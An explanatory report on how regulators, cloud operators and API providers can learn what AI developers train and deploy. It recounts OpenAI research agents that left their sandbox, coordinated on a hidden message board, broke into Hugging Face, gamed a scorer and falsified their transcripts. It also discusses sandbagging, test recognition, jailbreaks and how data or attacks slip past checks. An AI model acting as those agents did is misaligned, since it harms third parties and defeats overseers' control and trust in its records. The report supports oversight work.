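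Job size is another limitation. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on accelerators did not yet support workloads spread over several GPUs, which would rule out both of the 512-chip runs. Ansari's source was an earlier paper, which also said that Nvidia had suggested adding support in its next generation, so the newest machines may already support such workloads.

If the technology works at that scale, operators will know even less about what their customers are doing. Developers have good reasons to want this, since it also protects their weights from dishonest employees of the operator. But the same hardware allows attestation, which a developer could use to prove claims to a regulator.

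### Proving one fact

Suppose the customer training on web pages and books wants to show a regulator that its data contains no biological sequences. A proof might go as follows:

1. The developer and the regulator agree on a program that searches a dataset for biological sequences. Each calculates the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. The developer loads the program into a TEE on the operator's machine, and the hardware calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
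3. The regulator sends a random number. The hardware sends back a report containing that number, the hash and a new public key for the program, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip. The random number shows that the report is fresh, and the hash shows that the agreed program is running.
4. The developer sends its encrypted dataset into the TEE, where the program decrypts and searches it.
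5. The program sends out a signed statement containing the dataset's hash and the answer "none found". The regulator checks the signature with the public key from step 3.
6. The training software also runs inside TEEs. It accepts only data with the hash from step 5, and signs a statement linking that hash to the hash of the finished weights.

The regulator receives an answer and some hashes, but can't reconstruct the data or the model from them. The operator sees only encrypted traffic. Heim and colleagues call the customer the attester and the party that checks the result the verifier. The verifier could be a regulator or the operator itself.

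Without the last step, a developer could have one dataset checked and train on another. It is also the hardest step, because every chip in the training run has to take part.

The proof can be no more reliable than the program that searches the data. A developer could replace the four letters of DNA with four common English words, and a program looking for long strings of A, C, G and T would find nothing. The signed statement would be genuine, but the conclusion drawn from it would be wrong. Heim and colleagues single out detecting biological sequence data as a problem that needs further work.

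The proof also covers only one training run. To show that it had not trained a biological model anywhere else, the developer would have to account for all of its computing. Ansari describes a proposal to do this with an extra processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case, that would monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip.

### What worked by 2026

Some of the parts were already on sale. Operators were renting out machines with TEEs, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence was checking the firmware of enrolled chips using the same kind of signed report as in step 3. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that several organisations, including OpenMined and Mithril Security, were developing software to audit finished models in this way. There had been less work on auditing training. One published method could verify which data a developer had used, but it required the developer to share sensitive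 data with the verifier, which this kind of audit is largely meant to avoid.

Two years later, Ansari still classed the use of TEEs to prove facts about AI workloads as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype. The full six-step proof for a large training run was therefore still a proposal.

Ansari gives the same rating to proof-of-learning, which doesn't need a TEE. The developer regularly saves a copy of the weights during training and records which data it used in between. A verifier picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training between them and checks that it gets the same result. This takes much less computing than repeating the whole run, but the verifier needs the data and weights. One suggestion is to run the check on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. In principle, a mathematical proof could avoid sharing anything, but such proofs currently take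 too much computing for a large training run.

### The constitutional argument against forcing operators to look

Instead of waiting for this technology, a government might order operators to inspect their customers' data. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu argues that in the United States such an order could violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

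The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so anyone invoking it must first show that an operator would be acting on the government's behalf. Courts have considered a similar question about images of child sexual abuse. American law requires online companies to report such images if they find them, but not to search for them, and several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily are not government agents. Lu concludes that operators could safely report what they already know. But Lu also concludes that a law requiring them to open training data would probably make them agents, since there is no public sign that they do this for their own purposes.

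The next premise is that customers can reasonably expect their data to stay private. Lu compares encrypting a file to locking a briefcase, and cites a court that likened encrypted files to items in an opaque container. The law professor Orin Kerr, however, argued in 2001 that encryption is more like translating a text into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. The reply to Kerr is that nobody can realistically guess a modern encryption key, whereas anyone can learn a language. Courts have not settled whether customers can reasonably expect privacy for data in the cloud.

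Lu must then address the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied it to the phone numbers a caller dials, but distinguished those from what the caller says. In Lu's view, a customer's training data is like what the caller says.

Finally, the customer must not have consented to the search. Courts are divided on this. One found that a user had consented to a search of files on Microsoft's OneDrive by accepting the terms of service, while another held that email customers kept their right to privacy even though their provider's terms let it read their messages. The large cloud operators tell customers that they control their own data, which Lu thinks makes consent hard to establish. This may be the easiest premise for a government to attack, because it could require operators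 to include a clear warning about inspections in their terms. But if every operator had the same warning, a customer's consent might not be voluntary.

The Amendment prohibits only unreasonable searches, so the inspection could be legal even if all four premises are correct. A judge could still issue a warrant for one suspected customer's data. The argument is much stronger against routine inspection of every customer.

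The First Amendment argument is about confidential computing and customer-held keys. If an operator can't decrypt its customers' data, a law requiring it to inspect that data would in effect require it to write software that breaks its own protection. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. Lu argues that the operators' encryption software expresses their public commitment to privacy, so making them undermine it would force them to express a view they reject. The government would then need to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks a law requiring a way into every customer's data would fail this test, because only a fraction of the data could relate to dangerous models.

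This is the weaker of the two arguments. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool that nobody outside the company reads looks more like the second. The courts nearly decided the question in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way first.

### How private are usage records?

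Lu largely accepts that regulators can ask for usage records instead of content. Operators collect figures such as chip-hours for their own business, much as a phone company records dialled numbers, so Lu expects the third-party doctrine to apply. Requiring operators to report these figures should also satisfy the First Amendment, because courts generally let governments require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if this isn't too burdensome.

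The comparison with dialled numbers became less secure after Lu's note appeared. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery had obtained Google's records of phones near the scene. A lower court had said that this was not a search because the defendant had voluntarily shared two hours of location data with Google. The Supreme Court disagreed. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports a 6–3 vote and quotes the majority's view that police intrude on a protected interest even when they demand the records "for only a limited time". The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that the Court sent the question of whether the search was lawful back to the appeals court.

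The decision shows that a record can be protected even though a company holds it, so it matters how much the record reveals. It doesn't make an invoice private, because a company's chip-hours can't reveal a person's religion, illnesses and friendships the way a phone's movements can.

Detailed usage records can reveal a lot about a training run. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and some related values, so that it can restart after a crash. A checkpoint often takes up about 14 bytes for each weight. If an operator's disk readings show the customer writing 98 gigabytes every few hours, it can guess that the model has about 7 billion weights. It can then use its estimate of the total compute to work out the number of tokens:

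2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations ÷ (6 × 7 billion weights) ≈ 6 trillion tokens

Developers often keep both figures secret. The checkpoint times would also show when the run began and roughly when it ended, which could help a competitor predict a product launch. Heim and colleagues warn that some kinds of metadata could expose details of the customer's data.

The privacy claim is thus weakest for monthly totals and stronger for months of second-by-second readings. A regulator that wanted to avoid a legal fight would ask for the totals, but these, and even the checkpoint sizes, would be the same for the text run and the DNA run. To tell the two apart, the regulator would need a revealing label or email, a tip-off, or information from the developer.

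## What the model can do: the developer's knowledge and its reports

The company that trained a model on DNA knows what data it used and can test what the model does. Chip sellers and cloud operators normally can't do either, so regulators learn about a model's abilities mostly from the developer, which has a stake in what it reports. But developers don't know everything about their models. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running inside OpenAI took part in an attack on another company's servers, and the victim discovered it before OpenAI did.

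### What only the developer holds

Besides its training data and code, the developer has the checkpoints it saved during training. Each is a working model, so testing them in order can show when an ability appeared, or which change in training produced an unwanted behavior. An outsider who uses the released product sees only the last version, with safeguards added.

Developers often test a model with its safeguards switched off to find out what it could do if someone bypassed them. They choose which tests to run and, within legal limits, which results to publish.

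Outsiders may not know that a model exists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an internal model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 and has no plans to release. The model behind most of the July attack was also for internal research, and few OpenAI staff used it. No customers used it, so none could notice its strange behavior.

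Developers also use models as agents in their own work, for instance to write code and run experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the risks from these agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All four companies took part voluntarily.

A developer's plans are even harder to observe. A cloud operator may know that a customer has reserved 100,000 accelerators for March without knowing what the customer hopes the resulting model will be able to do.

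### What a test can miss

A test score records what a model did with particular instructions, tools and time. A model that fails a programming task might succeed with a clearer prompt or another hour. Developers try to draw out a model's full ability, but they can't try everything, so a test is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't.

Rare behaviour is easy to miss altogether. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs, the chance that 1,000 test runs include no example is:

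(1 − 0.0001)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.90, or 90%

If the developer then gives the model a million similar tasks, it should expect about 100 examples.

Tests can also become too easy. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Its models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer measure how much more the models could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim. The employees may well have been right, but a regulator can't repeat their experience of working with the model.

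A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, or may deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. More tests of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because the model might recognise those too.

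ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running in July, could overstate or understate a model's ability. It gives a model a piece of software with a known weakness and asks it to break in and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Failing some tasks reveals nothing about a model's ability, because those tasks are impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the weakness in about 30–40% of the target programs doesn't actually let anyone in.

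A pass could be just as uninformative. The agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by cheating. The score also didn't measure the ability of hundreds of agents to work together for days against a real company, which turned out to matter most.

### What OpenAI did not see in July 2026

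An agent is a copy of a model that has tools and a task. OpenAI intended the agents in these tests to have no contact with one another and no internet access. In May 2026, during earlier training runs, some agents had begun leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both at about that time.

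On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had failed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, repaired the flaws they knew about and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders handling the 5 July incident. The repair happened to wipe the board, and the agents built another on 8 July.

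Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company had worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind the intrusion. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

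On 19 July a security alert warned OpenAI of unusual activity from a separate attack by agents on its own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. The two companies established the connection by comparing their records, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

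Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further, saying that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting out. One team did know, but its knowledge had not reached the people who needed it. If a regulator had asked the head of incident response on 6 July for a full account, an honest answer might therefore have left out the message board. A developer's report on itself contains what the people writing it know, which may be much less than the company's employees know between them.

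OpenAI's systems had also saved the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons about its task, but nobody had read them. One agent wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized." People could not have read it all in time. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, or roughly 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for each one. The 1,300 or so transcripts that investigators later examined would take one person about 195,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work.

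Software can read faster, and OpenAI already had software that could have helped. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but it was not running them on these tests. It was therefore monitoring its customers more closely than its own research agents. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun to examine the chains of thought of agents in training much more closely.

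### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and another group, Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and found that these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack seemed to grow out of efforts to learn how ExploitGym was scored.

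The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can mislead even if every transcript is genuine, because it contains only the kinds of activity the company thought to search for. After METR pointed out that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the results, it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

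That check compared one set of OpenAI's records with another, and agents had tried to tamper with both. They had researched ways to edit their transcripts because they expected the scoring program to read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, which showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases METR found were small experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it, so METR could not rule out that the agents had deleted or changed messages.

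METR also needed AI to read the material. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Agents using this model made up about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the model tended to accept the attackers' own view of what they were doing. METR did not catch the model lying deliberately, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover, and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own systems, and its response. METR therefore could not say why OpenAI had failed to act on the warnings, and it did not check OpenAI's report. The dates on which OpenAI noticed things in May, June and July come from OpenAI alone.

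METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. After the incident, METR called for independent investigations that would also look for root causes, such as training that had rewarded the bad behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months.

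### Not knowing, leaving out and misstating

A developer's report can be wrong because the company doesn't know something, leaves out something it knows, or knowingly says something false. A reader may not be able to tell which of these happened.

Anthropic has documented a case in which it did not know what its own models had done. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that there was no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found a fourth incident, from January, in that set in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about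 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious.

The July statement was therefore incomplete, even though Anthropic had looked carefully and chosen to publish. The company found the gap while preparing records for an outsider. A developer that must hand over its files has a reason to check them again, so outside review can improve a report even before the reviewer starts reading.

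Anthropic also failed to notice for eleven months that its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons were off for contractors' conversations, of which The Next Web counted 133 million. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that the company then raised its past rating of the risk. Unlike a hidden ability, the filters' status was something someone could have checked in Anthropic's own software at any time.

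The public version of Anthropic's August report, for example, left out the company's central estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. It said that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR was able to read, in which the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

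The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But a reader might assume a factor of 1.3, and would not learn that Anthropic thought 2.1 was possible. Individual omissions of this kind are hard to object to, since every summary leaves things out, and hard to detect without access to the longer version.

No leading developer has been shown to have knowingly put a false statement in a safety report. The nearest example concerns marketing. In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 model's high ranking on a public leaderboard, but the version it had submitted, which its announcement called experimental, was not the one it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different tests, and that the results "were fudged a little bit". Outsiders discovered the discrepancy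 because they could download the released model and try it. They can't check an internal model or an unpublished safety test this way, so the absence of proven lies in safety reports is only weak evidence that there have been none.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR has reviewed the August report in stages, with different degrees of access. Its October review covered misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but could not check its accuracy against the underlying records.

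Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed that level mainly to the limits of what the models could do, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the models' limits are the main protection, the rating could become outdated as soon as Anthropic trains a more capable model.

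The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This omission matters more than the one about research speed because it made a safeguard look better than it was. There can still be good reasons to keep such examples private, since describing what monitoring misses could help somebody evade it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

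In November METR published two more assessments, based on much greater access to unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that the public may see much less of the evidence than an evaluator does. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that the redactions mattered and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that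 more evidence exists, but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

Some of the uncertainty would have remained even if nothing had been redacted. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Even with the data, the company couldn't determine exactly how much faster its research was going.

### Evaluators inside the company

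Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let evaluators work inside the company for longer periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six staff have company equipment and workspace. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

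The terms differ from each other, and from those of METR's earlier work:

| Work | What the evaluators can examine | What the company can do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face investigation, August | Transcripts and messages from a period that OpenAI chose | Redact non-public information |
| METR's misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto |
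| METR team at Anthropic, announced October | Internal information and tools, much as an employee can | Require redactions, but not veto |
| Four groups at OpenAI, announced November | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't block METR's reports. This is a real improvement on October's terms, because an evaluator that a company can silence will publish mostly good news, and readers can't know how many reports were withheld. Anthropic describes the redactions it can require as narrow, but the November assessment shows that redactions can still cover most of the important evidence. METR's right to say when they do may be as valuable as its protection from a veto.

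OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations, which may notice different things. But an agreed scope limits what an evaluator can follow up. An employee who finds something odd in a test result can look at the training run that produced the model. An evaluator whose agreement covers only test results would have to ask for access, as METR did when it needed more transcripts in August. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, which include the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

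Anthropic says that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's policy of taking no payment for such assessments partly meets this standard, but METR still depends on developers for access.

Anthropic has compared the METR team to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. The work is similar, but banks are legally required to open their books to government examiners, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. Access alone may not be enough either. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

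### What developers must disclose by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or have begun to. Most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including models the public may never hear about.

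Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, so an incident they haven't noticed has no deadline. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would count, though the false transcript entries might qualify.

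The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake like Anthropic's incomplete search would probably qualify. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 doesn't appoint anyone to read those full versions. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement. The law does protect employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the most likely source of evidence that a published summary has left something out.

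New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the Californian law closely. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline helps only once the company has recognised the incident. New York doesn't require an outside audit either.

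The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power to check what developers report. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can ask to see, and to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, manage the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first incident report, depending on the harm. Signatories also send the AI Office a detailed report on each systemic-risk model by the time they release it.

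In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code, so an official could repeat a developer's test instead of relying on a report of it. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

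The European rules have a gap that the Californian ones do not. They apply to models on the EU market, and The Next Web points out that they may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, played a much smaller part. If regulators can inspect only released models, they may miss the most capable ones, which developers often use internally first.

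Courts and prosecutors can also obtain internal records after an incident. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident in August, and that other states asked the company to preserve its documents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit lets the state demand emails and logs that no disclosure law would have required OpenAI to release. The state could use them to establish who at OpenAI knew what in May, which METR's investigation did not cover.

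In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor with access to test logs and incident records could find omissions that readers of the published report would miss. Their access will depend largely on their contracts with the companies they audit.

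## What a model is asked: the API provider's view

Once a model is on sale, its provider can see what people ask it to do, which safety tests don't reveal. Queries have to be readable on the provider's machines for the model to answer them. The provider typically keeps the text for a month or two, and staff read very little of it. A developer that sells its model through another company's cloud may never receive the queries.

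### One query, step by step

Suppose a law firm uses document software to send OpenAI a 30-page lease and ask whether the tenant can end it early. The software company holds the OpenAI account, and the request includes its API key.

The request is encrypted in transit. If the software uses OpenAI's American or European address, Cloudflare, a network company the law firm has probably never dealt with, decrypts the request on OpenAI's behalf and briefly handles the lease in readable form.

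OpenAI records which account sent each request and how many tokens it contained, partly for billing. It classes these details as system data, so its promises about customer content don't cover them. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" or "possible fraud", check the request and the model's reply for misuse.

While the model processes the lease, the machine saves intermediate results to reuse if the next question is about the same document. OpenAI may keep these on the machine, encrypted, for up to 24 hours. The law firm gets its answer within seconds. By default, OpenAI can record the question, lease and answer in an abuse-monitoring log, along with the classifiers' results. It keeps the log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the data to protect its services or other people from harm.

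Some features create more copies. If the software uploads the lease as a file or uses OpenAI's service for storing conversations, that copy stays until the customer deletes it. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, when a query on its cloud uses Google Search, Google keeps the search terms for up to three days. When a query uses Google Maps, it keeps the prompt and answer for 30 days. Customers can avoid this only by not using the feature.

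Courts can also extend these periods. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ordinary API traffic. The order stayed in force until September.

The usual rules differ between providers:

| Service | How long prompts and answers stay | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Software, and staff unless the customer has an exemption |
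| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | Software, and approved reviewers in cases such as a flag |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | Software, and authorised staff after a flag |
| Ordinary Gemini models on Google Cloud | Up to 90 days for prompts that Google logs after a flag | Software, and authorised staff after a flag |

The Gemini API figure comes from Google's *Abuse monitoring*. On Google Cloud, Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging by default, so it may know less about what its largest customers ask than about what a small company on standard terms asks.

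In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises API customers that it will delete their data within 30 days. Its *API and data retention* page says the company doesn't keep conversations by default, except for its most capable models. Both can be true, since data deleted at once is also deleted within 30 days. But a regulator who wanted last week's queries to an older Claude model couldn't tell from these pages whether Anthropic still had them.

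### Contracts for keeping nothing

A law firm may not want a provider to keep its clients' documents at all. Providers offer approved customers zero data retention, under which they process the text and don't store it afterwards.

Even under a zero-retention contract, the provider still has its billing records. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it may know that an account sent something suspicious without having the text. If its software flags a session, Anthropic may also keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that it suspects show child sexual abuse, because American law requires it to report them.

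OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. The notice is fair to honest businesses, but it also alerts dishonest customers to the change.

### Checking one exchange at a time

A classifier can check an exchange without storing it, so a provider can use one even with zero retention. Some of the best published error rates are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which look for requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons. In early 2025 Anthropic tested them on 10,000 machine-written attempts to trick a Claude model into helping. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests.

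People did better than the machine-written attempts. Anthropic invited the public to try to get past the classifiers on eight questions, and four participants succeeded on all eight within about a week. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a new version of the classifiers wrongly refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

That rate is low, but providers have a lot of traffic. If 10 million harmless exchanges a day went through the classifier, it would stop about 5,000 of them. Checking each one for two minutes would take 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people.

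Classifiers for hacking are likely to do worse, because a criminal and a security tester may send identical requests. Even a person who read the whole exchange could mistake one for the other. To tell them apart, the provider usually needs to know what else the account has been doing.

### Summarising traffic that nobody reads

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for finding out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. It has four steps:

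1. A Claude model notes basic facts about each conversation, such as its topic and language.
2. Another program groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. Claude writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details.
4. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings that staff can browse.

Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, because a summary of a very small group could identify someone. In a test on about 19,000 artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

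Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations and found that building web and mobile applications was the most common use, at over 10%. The system also exposed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but many of the accounts used prompts with the same structure. Clio also found mistakes by other classifiers, such as flagging job seekers who had uploaded their own CVs.

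Clio's minimum group size makes rare dangers hard to find. If one person in a million is trying to make a weapon, Clio will discard a group that small to protect privacy. Anthropic's safety staff could therefore use a less private version, with restricted access, that linked groups back to accounts.

Other projects have extended the method. In February 2025 Anthropic described a monitoring system that summarises individual sessions and then summarises the summaries, to spot harms, such as click fraud, that become visible only across many sessions. In September 2025 the company analysed a million API exchanges and found that 77% handed a task over to Claude with little human involvement. The same month, OpenAI published a study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, which software classified without any researcher reading them.

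A regulator can get a good idea from these studies of what people generally use a model for, but can learn much less about whether anyone is misusing it. The provider also chooses the sample and the categories.

### Linking requests and accounts

Some attacks are hard to recognise from a single request. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times in the hope that one version will get through. If each version had a 0.5% chance, an attacker who tried 500 would probably succeed:

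1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.92, or 92%

A provider could catch this attacker by counting flags on the account, even if it had deleted the text. Counting wouldn't catch someone who split an attack into harmless-looking pieces, because none of the pieces would raise a flag. The provider would need to compare requests, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for a stricter rule. Since 9 June 2026, customers of Anthropic's most capable models have had to accept 30 days' retention, even if they had zero-retention contracts. By default nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text, and any access a reviewer gets is recorded in a log that the reviewer can't alter.

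Many banks, hospitals and law firms found this hard to accept, so Anthropic and OpenAI looked for ways to compare requests without holding them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August. The customer stores the text on its own systems, or on OpenAI's with a key that only the customer has. OpenAI's software searches the text for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of any alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention.

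Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the text in their own cloud accounts. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. This suits a bank whose API key has been stolen, since the bank knows which requests its employees didn't send. It would be little use if the customer itself were misusing the model. Anthropic limits the scheme to eligible organisations, and the ones it has named are mostly banks and large companies, for which that risk is probably small.

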